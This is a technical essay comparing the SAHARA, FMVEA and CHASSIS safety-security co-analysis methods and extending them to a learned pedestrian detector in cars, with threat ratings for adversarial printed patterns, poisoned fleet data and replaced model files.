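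The platoon study's repeatability grades are therefore predictions. Cioroaica and colleagues introduce them with "We think", and reason that SAHARA and FMVEA prescribe every step while CHASSIS leaves more open to interpretation. Schmittner and colleagues had also warned that new experts could bring new viewpoints to a CHASSIS analysis and change its results. However, *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) lists FMEA, on which FMVEA builds, among the techniques that depend on the analyst's subjective judgement.

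The repeatability of FMEA has been tested in medicine. Two teams from different hospitals in the same English trust each analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Both divided the process into the same five main steps, and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 failures were on both lists. The teams also scored the failures so differently that they would have tackled them in a different order.

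Even if the teams had agreed, their lists could have been incomplete. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the same teams' work with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were doses that staff had failed to give, which was the most common failure in the reports and one that neither team had thought of. The sample is small, and Shebl and colleagues note that such databases capture only a small proportion of incidents.

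The result gives reason to doubt the "high" repeatability of FMVEA. The hospital teams followed fixed steps and agreed on how the process worked, but disagreed about how it could fail. However, FMVEA gives its users six kinds of threat to consider, which might make two lists of attacks more alike than two lists of failures.

*Towards increased reliability by objectification* gives rules for choosing the rating classes in HARA, the method on which SAHARA builds, and reports a test of them in a workshop with international safety experts. Automotive IQ's *WORKSHOP INVITATION* describes four rounds of 25 minutes. Groups rated a given hazard without the rules in the first two rounds and with them in the last two, and members changed tables after the first and third rounds. The ratings varied less with the rules. But by the time the experts used the rules, they had heard each other's arguments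 for almost an hour, which could alone have brought their ratings closer together.

The workshop also gave the experts the hazard to rate, whereas a SAHARA team has to find its threats first. Two teams using the same rating tables could agree on the rating of every threat they both found and still produce very different lists of threats.

Language models make it easy to repeat an analysis. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which models carry out STPA. They fixed the settings that control randomness in a model's output and found the process stable with models from five vendors. The analyses identified 45 to 183 dangerous commands per system. One of their earlier results, a jump to full coverage of a list of safety principles, disappeared when they repeated the work under these settings.

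Getting the same answer twice from one analyst under fixed settings is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between analysts. When Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design, a strong pair of models recovered 18 of 21 principles for how such a tool should behave, while a weaker pair recovered 12. As with the hospital teams, results differed when different analysts followed the same procedure.

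They also had to decide when two findings are the same, a problem that affects every test of this kind. Their first version compared labels and reported total disagreement whenever two models had different names for the same controller. Comparing the words in each finding worked better, but for most kinds of finding it still gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than comparing meanings did. Anyone who repeats a CHASSIS analysis will have to decide, for example, whether "double transmission" and "blocked channel" count as one misuse case or two.

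### Can merging hide a conflict?

The oldest objection to co-analysis predates all three methods. Eames and Moffett (1999), in *The Integration of Safety and Security Requirements*, studied the requirements of an air traffic control system. They saw problems with developing safety and security requirements in isolation, but warned that a unified approach "might actually hide the requirements conflicts that it aims to resolve" (quoted by Torkildson and colleagues). They also feared that developers using one would understand the system less well and analyse neither property thoroughly.

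For example, a safety team might require a car's doors to unlock after any crash signal, so that rescuers can reach the passengers. A security team might require the car to ignore any unlocking signal whose sender it cannot verify, because a thief could forge one. These requirements conflict if a crash damages the electronics needed to verify the sender. If both requirements are written down, someone may notice the conflict. A single team responsible for both safety and security might instead write from the outset that "the doors must unlock after a verified crash signal". That requirement seems complete, but it does not show that passengers could be trapped if verification fails.

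In reply, Torkildson and colleagues say that analysts should closely examine how safety and security depend on each other. They use the four relationships described earlier, and a team that had to choose one for the two door requirements would probably choose "conflict". But this reply works only if the team writes the requirements separately before combining them, so the objection is partly right.

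Lisova and colleagues distinguish unified approaches, which analyse safety and security in one activity, from parallel ones, which need an additional activity to harmonise the results. For a team with 20 safety requirements and 20 security requirements, that activity involves 400 pairs. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, offer a taxonomy of common areas of conflict, which could help a team decide which pairs to check first. Separate teams can also exchange results at agreed points in a project. Schmittner, Ma and colleagues associate this "interaction point" approach with the second edition of ISO 26262, and announced research on it as part of a project starting in 2017.

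The objection applies to the three methods to different degrees, because none of them merges everything. It applies least to CHASSIS, whose users look for accidents and attacks in separate sessions and write both kinds of requirement at the end. The risk with FMVEA is closer to the opposite. Torkildson and colleagues point out that a team can fill in the failure rows and the threat rows independently and overlook how they interact. SAHARA brings threats into the hazard analysis but has no step for comparing the resulting countermeasures. None of the four comparisons measured how many conflicts a method revealed or concealed. Researchers could measure this by planting known conflicts in a system description and counting how many the teams find.

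### The three methods side by side

| | SAHARA | FMVEA | CHASSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A breakdown of the system into functions | A list of components and their connections | Use cases and sequence diagrams |
| Where safety and security meet | Critical threats pass into the hazard analysis | Failures and attacks share a table and a severity scale | Both analyses start from the same use cases and guidewords, and both end in requirements |
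| Output | Rated threats, and hazards with safety goals | A table of failure modes and threat modes with their causes and effects | Safety and security requirements, with diagrams of misuse |
| Rating | SecL for every threat, plus an ASIL for hazards | Severity times probability, with a separate probability scale for attacks | None |

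## Why learned components do not fit the original methods

SAHARA, FMVEA and CHASSIS share five assumptions that hold for a temperature sensor or a radio but not for a component that learns from data. The example of a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians shows where each assumption fails.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. The car's radar detects an object ahead and works out how soon the car will reach it. If that is in less than four seconds, a learned detector checks the camera picture, and the car brakes if the detector finds a pedestrian. The rest of this example is invented for illustration. Cars send pictures back to the manufacturer, for instance when the driver braked hard and the system did not. Every three months the manufacturer retrains the detector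 on these pictures and sends the new version to the whole fleet over the air.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. The car may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake hard for something else, such as a traffic cone ("ghost braking"). They consider the failure to brake easier to control, because the driver can still brake but cannot counteract ghost braking.

### A detector without a full specification

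An FMEA team can tell when a valve has failed because the valve has a written specification. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO 26262 also starts from a specification, which it takes to be safe, and deals only with departures from it. This approach does not suit perception systems, the paper argues, because they occasionally err even when nothing is broken. Nobody can specify which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so developers use training data instead.

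Developers can specify a level of performance. SMIRK's detector must recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93 percent, and may miss at most 7 percent of them within 50 metres, so a single missed pedestrian does not violate the specification. In 99 percent of sequences of five pictures, which take half a second, the detector may miss a pedestrian in no more than one picture. This limits repeated misses of the same person, but only statistically. If one pedestrian in 10,000 wears a certain rain cape, the detector could miss that person in every picture and still meet all three targets.

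SMIRK also has a requirement to identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance", and failing to detect the pedestrian in the rain cape would violate it. But no test can cover every possible appearance, so the team can never confirm that the detector meets this requirement.

Such errors fall mainly under ISO 21448, but the boundary between it and ISO 26262 is not sharp. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a sensor that loses calibration with age, which may fall under either standard.

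SAHARA and CHASSIS start from what the car does, so the missing specification causes less trouble for them than for FMVEA. Applying the guideword "no" to "brake for a pedestrian" identifies the missed pedestrian, whatever caused the miss. FMVEA needs a new list of failure modes, such as missed, invented and misplaced pedestrians, and a probability scale based on error rates. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes similar evidence that a pedestrian detector reaches a required performance in a defined environment. A list can't include conditions that nobody has thought of. Finding those takes an extra step like the one in ISO 21448, where developers search for unknown dangerous situations and estimate how likely the car is to encounter more of them.

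### A pattern in the street

SAHARA and FMVEA both use STRIDE, in which every threat violates a security property such as integrity. Threat scenarios in ISO/SAE 21434 are also based on violations of security properties, as *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) explains.

A printed pattern is hard to describe in these terms. In a test reported in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a moving car filmed a person holding a sheet of A4 paper. The detector recognised the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but failed completely when the sheet carried the pattern. Yet the camera image was accurate, and nobody had altered a message or gained any access rights.

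Analysts have classified such attacks in different ways. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, apply HARA and the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434 to camera perception, and treat a crafted object in the scene as a violation of the integrity of sensor data. *SecMLOps* (2026) applies STRIDE to a learned pedestrian detector and lists manipulated pictures under both spoofing and tampering. It treats the source of the pictures as an outside party, which Hernan and colleagues check only for spoofing and repudiation, so a team following their rules would not check the source for tampering.

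The safety and security teams can also both miss the attack. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, and Borg and colleagues gave security a low priority for that reason. A security team looking for a compromised asset may not find one. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that researchers usually treat adversarial inputs as a cybersecurity issue, although these inputs are related to the main open problems of ISO 21448.

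A new list of threats would fix most of these problems. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps the six STRIDE categories but widens them, so that tampering, for example, includes contaminating the training data. A team could also add a seventh category for misleading input that arrives through a normal channel. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) proposes the more thorough change of asking whether an attacker can defeat the system's objective, rather than whether they can compromise a resource. CHASSIS needs the least change because a misuse case only has to end in harm.

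### A component that changes every three months

All three methods describe a system as it is at the time of the analysis. In the example, that description is out of date after three months.

Retraining usually aims to improve average performance, but individual results can get worse. Suppose the old detector misses 200 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 100. If the old detector found 60 of those 100, the update has halved the misses but created 60 new ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) uses the term "negative flips" for such cases. If most of the 60 are wheelchair users, an FMVEA row that rates "misses a wheelchair user" as rare is now wrong. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) found in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* that developers have difficulty preventing such losses because the data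 drive the update. In their case study on car images collected at Fujitsu, they suppressed such losses for one chosen class.

Retraining also gives attackers repeated opportunities. *Mirage* (2026) presents a poisoning attack on detectors that use laser scanners. The attacker needs only to get a limited number of doctored samples into the training data, for instance by compromising data collection, and does not need to control the training. The samples keep their correct labels, so a person checking them would probably not notice the poisoning. Ordinary tests may miss it too, as in the earlier example of the red bag.

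A detector can get worse as the world changes, even if it is not retrained. *SecMLOps* warns that models may fail silently when their inputs drift from the training data, as might happen if a new type of scooter became popular.

In their boat study, Torkildson and colleagues write that FMVEA and STPA-Sec results need updating when the design changes. They expect CHASSIS to cope more easily with a changing environment because it is less formal. But retraining a learned component does not change the components or connections shown in a diagram of the car, so a team using any of these methods could easily overlook it.

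The methods need a new step after each retraining, because better lists and scales cannot solve this problem. In this step, the team repeats the tests behind its ratings and reopens any entry whose result has got worse. Manufacturers could add the step to their existing process for managing software updates. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025) explain in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that UN Regulation R156 requires a certified system for managing these updates, intended to show that they do not add cyber risks.

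### One weakness behind an accident and an attack

Schmittner and colleagues gave FMVEA separate chains for failures and attacks. This separation works well when the causes, such as a worn memory cell and an impostor, have only their effect in common.

In a learned detector, an accidental failure and an attack may have the same cause. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that a network's sensitivity to small changes in its input both causes dangerous errors and lets attackers manipulate it. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, trace this sensitivity to the nonlinearity that makes such models powerful. The rain cape could trigger it by chance, and the printed pattern by design.

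Pavlitska and colleagues' tables show how hard it is to separate accidents from attacks. Their HARA table, which should cover accidents, lists "crafted adversarial inputs" as the source of one hazard, and their threat table includes the same kind of attack. They acknowledge that they based the ratings in both tables on their own judgement.

If a team enters one weakness in two unrelated rows, it may underestimate how much depends on that weakness and fix only half of the problem. For example, adding pictures of rain capes to the training data could prevent the accident but leave the pattern just as effective. An attacker could also use an accident report that explains why the detector missed someone as a starting point.

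Poisoning is different, because the attacker creates a weakness that was not there before. FMVEA's separate chains suit that case well.

An extra column naming the shared weakness would be enough to record the connection. A shared robustness rating could also record it. Benyahya and colleagues mention earlier work that added such a factor to the threat analysis, but they note that it complicates the risk calculation. Measuring the strength of the connection would require a new step. Armato and colleagues derive their correlation factors from the structure of a circuit, but a neural network has no comparable structure to trace. Nolte and colleagues describe the largest models as having up to trillions of interacting parameters, too many for an engineer to follow. The team would therefore have to test, for example, whether retraining on rain capes also makes the detector more resistant to printed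 patterns.

### One pattern and a whole fleet

SAHARA and FMVEA rate each attack as something that happens to one system, which is reasonable if every attack requires hiding a device in a particular car. But a pattern that works on one car in the example will probably work on every car with the same version of the detector, and making another copy takes only a sheet of paper. The pattern may also work on other manufacturers' cars. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, designed a pattern that hides people from several detectors, without assuming knowledge of the target detector's internals.

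Results from commercial products are more mixed. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that some published attacks always worked against certain functions of commercial systems but did not work as well against others, so the overall success rate was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected. This might help less against attacks on pedestrian detection, because pedestrians move.

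Combining sensors could also protect a car, but there is little evidence on how well. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, finds that researchers have paid little attention to the logic that combines sensors, although safety depends on it in practice. In the example, the radar detects the pedestrian with the pattern, but the car brakes only if the camera detector also detects them, so the radar alone does not protect them. SMIRK also checks for unusual pictures and physically impossible results, but only after the detector has reported a pedestrian. These checks can therefore prevent ghost braking but cannot recover a missed pedestrian.

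Accidents are correlated because a harmful update reaches thousands of cars at about the same time, and all of them may then fail to detect wheelchair users. HARA's severity classes do not account for the number of cars affected.

Adding a scale for the number of vehicles affected would correct this assumption if teams apply it to failures as well as attacks. The DREAD scheme, which Macher and colleagues later adopted, already has a rating for affected users.

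### Testing the boat study's argument

Torkildson and colleagues concluded that FMVEA, STPA-Sec and CHASSIS are all insufficient for autonomous systems that learn. Such systems are harder to review because they are increasingly "black boxes", and they need continuous verification because they can learn. The researchers still thought that STPA-Sec and CHASSIS might do better than FMVEA, because "the operational level is the same regardless of system implementation", but they did not try any of the methods on a learned component.

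Nolte and colleagues support part of the argument. In their hypothetical case study, a pedestrian is about to step out from between parked vehicles. Without knowing whether the car uses machine learning, the analysts can identify the hazard and write the safety goal of preventing collisions with vulnerable road users. But they must then analyse the learned component separately, which leads to a requirement that the training data include labelled areas where a pedestrian could be hidden.

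The evidence against the argument concerns causes. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 studies that applied STPA, the basis of STPA-Sec, to systems that learn. Only two modelled the system's development as well as its operation. Qi and colleagues then extended STPA to cover development, and used it on an emergency braking system trained by trial and error. They found mistakes such as an incomplete reward function (the rule that scores the system's behaviour during training). Ordinary STPA could not find these mistakes because its model contained only the sensors, controller and actuators. The extended method takes more time, and Qi and colleagues made the comparison themselves, but the ordinary model clearly leaves out development.

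CHASSIS has the same limitation if its use cases cover only driving. A team that starts from "brake for a pedestrian" will identify the failure to detect a pedestrian but has little reason to consider tampered training images. An FMVEA team that lists the training data as a component has to ask how someone could tamper with it. FMVEA could therefore do better than the other two methods at finding causes that arise during training, contrary to the prediction. The result depends on whether the team counts training as part of the system. A CHASSIS team could include it by adding a use case such as "retrain the detector".

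Torkildson and colleagues expect STPA-Sec to suit systems with many sensors better than CHASSIS, which follows messages in sequence. In the braking example, the radar reports an object while the camera detector reports no pedestrian. That disagreement could be a sign of an attack, but a sequence diagram does not naturally draw attention to it.

Their call for continuous verification is easier to meet for this car than for a system that learns while it operates. Nolte and colleagues set such systems aside as posing additional challenges. The car's detector stays the same between updates, so the manufacturer can test each version before release. That would not be possible for a boat that changed its own model at sea.

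## Extending SAHARA to a learned perception function

A team can apply SAHARA's five steps unchanged to a pedestrian detector, but some of the ratings are odd, and the handover to HARA includes too little information about the detector. No published SAHARA analysis appears to cover a driving function that contains a learned component. The closest published work combines all or part of HARA with other kinds of threat analysis.

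### HARA combined with other threat analyses

The closest work is a 2026 workflow by Pavlitska and colleagues, which runs HARA alongside TARA, the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, on a camera perception system for vehicles that can drive themselves under at least some conditions. Both analyses start from the same description of the system and consider the same five limitations of neural networks: they perform poorly in unfamiliar situations, need a lot of computing power, are hard to explain, sometimes produce physically impossible outputs, and are sensitive to small changes in their input.

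Working through one list for both safety and security shows where their priorities differ. In this analysis, a network that reports a pedestrian in mid-air is a fairly minor safety problem but a larger security problem, because an attacker can place objects that provoke such reports. However, the two analyses run side by side and, unlike SAHARA, have no step that passes threats into the HARA. Pavlitska and colleagues also set aside three of their six assets, including the model update and training pipeline, because the five limitations do not directly affect them. They still cover poisoned training images, as a threat to the network's behaviour, but not a replaced model file.

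Other researchers focused on the driver. In *Threat/Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Agrawal, Achuthan and colleagues (2021) proposed a single framework for hazards and attacks and tried it on a rear-view camera. According to Benyahya and colleagues, the framework applies HARA's controllability rating to attacks. TARA+ does something similar, but they object that it assumes a driver who can intervene. Their own method, TARA 2.0, instead accounts for the vehicle's level of automation. They deliberately kept it separate from the safety assessment, so it is not a co-analysis.

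A dissertation by Ghosh applies ISO/SAE 21434 and STPA-Sec to the perception system of an automated vehicle, compares the two and then merges them. A later version, published with others, adds factors for mitigation and robustness. Benyahya and colleagues think the robustness factor complicates the risk calculation, but this version is the most direct attempt to include a property of the learned component in the risk rating.

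*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) starts from a guideword study instead. It adds malicious acts to the possible causes of each deviation and focuses on the interfaces of learned components, such as object detection. A similar case study, in the University of York's *1.4 Impact of security on safety*, found that threats to learned components were credible if an attacker could modify their inputs or outputs. It also identified alarms and monitoring that could be added to the test vehicle.

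SAHARA has had less attention. *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis, Risk Assessment and Design Patterns* (Dobaj, Ekert and colleagues, 2021) names it as a possible rating scheme for use with ISO/SAE 21434. Georg Macher, who led the work on SAHARA, is a co-author, but the paper uses a different scheme called HEAVENS for its example, a steering control unit.

### Three threats to the pedestrian detector

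Three threats could make the car in the running example, whose detector the manufacturer retrains every three months, fail to brake:

- **Printed pattern.** Someone designs a pattern that hides people from the detector, prints it on shopping bags and gives them away.
- **Poisoned fleet data.** Someone slips doctored pictures in among those the cars send back, so that the next version of the detector ignores anyone with a red bag.
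- **Replaced model file.** Someone with access to a parked car writes a different detector into its controller.

The ratings here are illustrative, as are the scales, which come from the battery example. R stands for resources, K for know-how and T for criticality.

| Threat | STRIDE category | R | K | T | SecL | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed pattern | Tampering (poor fit) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | C |
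| Poisoned fleet data | Tampering | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | C |
| Replaced model file | Tampering | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | C |

Dobaj and colleagues define tampering as manipulating data at rest or in transit. Altering training pictures or model files fits that definition, but putting a pattern on a shopping bag does not. No other STRIDE category fits the pattern well either, so the table lists it as an attack on integrity, as Pavlitska and colleagues do.

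All three threats have a T of 3, so they go on to HARA. There they lead to a hazard already on the list, the missed pedestrian, which is rated ASIL C with an attentive driver and ASIL D without one. Exposure is already in the highest class, so an attacker can't raise it by choosing when to attack. Pavlitska and colleagues give crafted inputs the worst controllability class, C3, because a highly automated car has no driver to fall back on.

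The know-how rating for the pattern does not quite fit the scale. K2 means detailed knowledge of this particular system, but the designer of a pattern needs to know about machine learning and may know nothing about the car. If the scale is taken literally, the designer is rated K1, for general technical knowledge, and the SecL rises to 3. A specialist in attacking neural networks would then get the same rating as an electronics hobbyist. EVITA, an older method for rating attacks on cars, avoids this by rating expertise and knowledge of the system separately.

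SAHARA's resources rating misses the main difficulty of poisoning. A laptop is enough to alter the pictures, but the attacker must also get them into the collection and then wait up to three months to find out whether the attack worked, and SAHARA rates neither access nor time. An employee of the company that labels the pictures might need no equipment at all, which would lower R to 0 and raise the SecL to 3. Pavlitska and colleagues consider poisoning easier than putting a sticker on a vehicle, because images are easy to inject and placing the sticker requires getting close. That ranking would reverse for a manufacturer that guards its training data well.

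The replaced file endangers people near one car, and the poisoned detector endangers people near every car in the fleet, yet both threats get ASIL C. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* has a rating called leverage that would distinguish them. Leverage is "scalable" if, for example, many vehicles share the secret key that the attacker wants, and "local" if each vehicle has its own key. A SAHARA team could add the same rating. Poisoned data and the printed pattern would be scalable, because the whole fleet shares one detector.

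A replaced file can also cause the system's other hazard, ghost braking. Suppose the new detector reports a pedestrian whenever the radar picks up a slower vehicle on a motorway. Reasonable ratings are S3, E4 and C3, which add up to 10 and give ASIL D. A team that looked only at missed pedestrians would underrate this threat, so the table should list a separate ASIL for each hazard a threat can cause.

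### Rating the first attacker or a later one

An expert may take months to design a pattern, but anyone can then print it. For somebody who downloads it, R and K are both 0, and the SecL rises from 2 to 4 although the car has not changed. EVITA's points, which Abouelnaga and Jakobs list, have the same effect. Up to six months of work counts for 10 points and expert skill for 6, so the designer's total is at least 16 and the feasibility is at most 3 out of 5. The person who prints the pattern gets 0 points for both time and skill.

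The ready-made device in the battery example caused a similar jump, but somebody has to build and sell each device, while copying a picture is free.

European security certification already separates the effort of working out an attack from the effort of carrying it out. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains how to calculate both for products such as tachographs, which record driving times in lorries. It calls working out the attack "identification" and carrying it out, for example once a script is public, "exploitation". Evaluators add the points for both phases, so the total measures the first attacker's effort, while the exploitation points alone would measure a later attacker's.

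*Automotive Hardware Attacks* uses the publication of an attack as a trigger for closer analysis. In one of its examples, each car has its own keys, and analysts can rate the attack from a summary unless someone publishes a comparable attack on the same family of security chips.

A workable rule for SAHARA, proposed here and not taken from a source, would be to rate the later attacker whenever people without expertise could reuse an expert's work on another car. The team would record the first attacker's rating next to the later attacker's. The three threats would then be rated as follows.

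| Threat | Can others reuse the expert's work? | SecL, first attacker | SecL under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed pattern | Yes, by printing it | 2 | 4 |
| Poisoned fleet data | Not without getting pictures into the collection again | 2 | 2 |
| Replaced model file | Only if one published tool works on every car | 1 | 1 or 3 |

For the model file, the SecL depends on whether a published tool works on every car of the same type. If it does, the user still needs special electronics (R2) but no know-how (K0), so the SecL is 3. If the tool needs a secret that differs from car to car, an expert has to extract it each time and the SecL stays at 1. The rule therefore gives a lower SecL to designs that use separate keys.

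Once a poisoned detector is on the road, anyone who hears about the red bag can use it. As long as the team has no sign of poisoning, it can reasonably rate the attack by how hard it is to get the pictures into the collection. If the team discovers a poisoned detector in its fleet, it should treat the SecL as 4 until every car has a clean version.

The main drawback of the rule is that it makes the SecL less useful for setting priorities. When K is 0 and T is 3, any attack that needs only ordinary tools gets SecL 4, so many attacks that people can copy will share the highest level. The first attacker's rating can help rank them. A manufacturer may also pay for protection against patterns that nobody ever publishes or that do not work on its detector. Testing the detector against published patterns would show which of them are a problem now, but would not predict new ones.

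A team could instead wait for publication and then raise the rating. This is cheaper, and a manufacturer that updates its detector every three months can respond fairly quickly. Waiting is sensible if retraining is likely to solve the problem, but it works less well if the remedy is a better sensor, which an update cannot add to cars already on the road. Rosenstatter and Olovsson note in *Open Problems when Mapping Automotive Security Levels to System Requirements* that 20 to 25 years can pass between the design of a security function and the end of the vehicle's life. An attack that only experts can carry out at the start of that period may be easy to copy long before the end.

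Even SecL 4 does not mean that an attack is likely. In *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty and Chen (2024) present what they call the first quantitative risk assessment of physical adversarial attacks on autonomous vehicles. They note that an attack can be highly successful and still put attackers off because it is conspicuous, expensive or hard to set up. An attacker who carried the pattern would also be the one the car hits, which is why the attacker in the example gives the bags away. Grosse and Alahi (2024), who reviewed over 170 papers for *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, rate exposure to an attack as well as its severity.

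Some people might wear such a pattern to hide from surveillance cameras. They would not be attacking the car, but it might still fail to brake for them.

### What HARA needs to know about the detector

In the battery example, the safety engineers needed to know little more than that a false temperature reading could disconnect the battery. "A printed pattern hides a pedestrian" is much less informative because it leaves out when the pattern works and how often the detector misses people who do not carry one. JRC, the European Commission's research centre, warns that vehicles may malfunction "in natural conditions or as a result of a cyber-attack", so the handover has to cover both.

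The conditions can change the outcome. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop. The car can probably still stop in time if the pattern stops working at 20 metres, but it will hit the pedestrian if the pattern works down to 5 metres. The safety engineers therefore need to know the range of distances at which the pattern works, along with the lighting, the angle of the pattern and the number of consecutive pictures in which the detector misses the person.

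Analysts should put these conditions in the safety requirements and the tests, not in the driving situation, where extra detail lowers the exposure class. For example, "a pedestrian at dusk with a patterned bag facing the camera" might get E2 instead of E4, which would reduce the rating from ASIL C to ASIL A.

The share of errors that need no attacker depends on the test used to measure it. Suppose the manufacturer simulates 10,000 crossings at dusk and the detector misses 30 of the pedestrians. It then repeats the crossings with the pattern on every pedestrian, and the detector misses 3,030, including the original 30. The share is 100 percent in the first test and about 1 percent in the second.

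On real roads, hardly anyone carries the pattern. If one pedestrian in 10,000 does, then out of a million pedestrians at dusk the detector misses about 3,000 whom it would have missed anyway and 30 more because of the pattern, so 99 percent of the misses would happen without an attacker. The detector is the same in both calculations, and only the number of people with the pattern differs. Nobody can predict that number reliably, so the handover should give both error rates, 0.3 percent without the pattern and 30.3 percent with it. Safety engineers can then calculate the share of misses caused by the pattern for any number of attackers they consider realistic.

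Reducing the two rates also requires different work. Better training data for dusk could reduce the 3,000 ordinary misses, which are by far the larger problem in this example. It might not reduce the misses caused by the pattern, in which case the perception function would still miss almost a third of the people who carry it.

Tools for joint analysis must be able to represent errors that start inside the detector. Fockel and colleagues generate diagrams that show how failures and attacks spread through an automated highway driving system. In their published example, the component that calculates whether the system may operate sends a wrong value only if it receives wrong values. A plausibility check compares the position from satellite navigation with the position from the car's sensors, so an error gets through only if both positions are wrong in a way the check does not detect. A learned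 detector, however, can produce a wrong result from an accurate picture. To include this error in such a diagram, the team would have to add an internal event such as "misses a pedestrian in a correct picture", with the two error rates attached.

For the printed pattern, the complete handover could look like this. The figures are invented, as before.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat | Printed pattern on a bag |
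| SecL | 4 (2 for the first attacker) |
| Possible hazard | Car does not brake for a pedestrian |
| Conditions | Dusk, 5 to 40 metres away, pattern facing the camera |
| Misses without the pattern | 30 of 10,000 crossings |
| Misses with the pattern | 3,030 of 10,000 crossings |
| Valid for | The current detector; repeat the tests after retraining |

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning among the standards they reviewed. The specification lists robustness and the ability to generalise among the safety-related properties of a model. They report that it recommends redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation, which usually means adding altered copies of existing examples to the training data.

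Robustness tests could supply two entries in the handover, the conditions and the misses with the pattern, if they include deliberate attacks as well as rain and noise. Generalisation tests could supply the misses without the pattern.

Redundancy in the example system needs more thought, because the radar cannot make the car brake unless the detector confirms its signal. Letting a clear radar signal alone trigger gentle braking would give the car some protection against all three threats, but it would also cause more ghost braking.

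Pavlitska and colleagues do not mention any rule for passing threats from a security analysis to HARA. They conclude that the standards they reviewed do not, even together, fully cover the limitations of neural networks. A team that extends SAHARA can use ISO/PAS 8800 to decide what to test, but may have to define its own format for the handover.

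## Extending FMVEA with failure and threat modes for data, training and models

An FMVEA table has a row for each way a component can fail and each way someone can attack it. When a system uses machine learning, the team first has to decide what to treat as a component. The pedestrian detector is a single file in the car, but its behaviour depends on pictures, labels and training software that never leave the manufacturer. Most published work on this problem extends FMEA, the technique FMVEA is based on, and only some of it covers attacks.

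### STRIDE-AI

The closest method to an FMVEA for machine learning is STRIDE-AI. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, described it in full, a year after a shorter conference paper. (The 2026 paper that widens the six STRIDE categories has the same name.)

STRIDE-AI is a four-step analysis that starts from assets, meaning anything people need or produce when they develop and use a model. The six categories of asset are data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts (such as hardware designs).

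1. The people responsible for a category of assets list what each asset should do.
2. The team notes what each function needs from other assets.
3. The team identifies defects that could impair a function, along with their causes or effects. These defects are the failure modes.
4. Security analysts use STRIDE to map the failure modes to threats.

A set of standard questions helps with the third step. "How could the asset be abused or misused?" prompts the team to think of attacks, while "What has gone wrong with this asset in the past?" is more likely to bring up accidents. Many of the resulting failure modes can result from either. Labelled data, for example, fail if enough items are missing or mislabelled. Validation data, which developers use to decide when to stop training, are more sensitive to changes. Mauri and Damiani warn that altering a single item may be enough to end training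 too early.

They also redefine the security properties behind STRIDE. Availability now means that the model computes useful outputs, clearly different from random noise, so a detector that runs on time but outputs random guesses would violate it. Authorization now means that only authorized parties can present inputs to the model. This definition suits a public road less well, because every pedestrian who walks past the camera presents an input without permission.

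The worked example is a system that predicts hardware failures at solar power stations. Data loggers at the stations sign their measurements and send them to the energy company. The company adds labels and passes the data to a separate platform, which trains the model. An attacker could tamper with the training data by adding invented measurements or changing labels. Mauri and Damiani rule out invented measurements because they would lack a logger's signature, but the signatures do not protect the labels because the company adds them after the loggers sign the data.

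They then rate three threats with DREAD, the scheme that Macher's group also adopted.

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing in the training data stream | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Tampering with the training data | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Tampering with the running of the model | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.2 |

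In the last row, someone with remote access makes the model run on a slower processor, so its predictions arrive too late. This threat scores higher than poisoned training data, although its damage rating is lower. Most of the gap comes from the ratings for affected users. These are hard to justify, since everyone who relies on a poisoned model is exposed to its errors. If both threats were rated 5 for affected users, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that DREAD is subjective and use it only for a quick first assessment.

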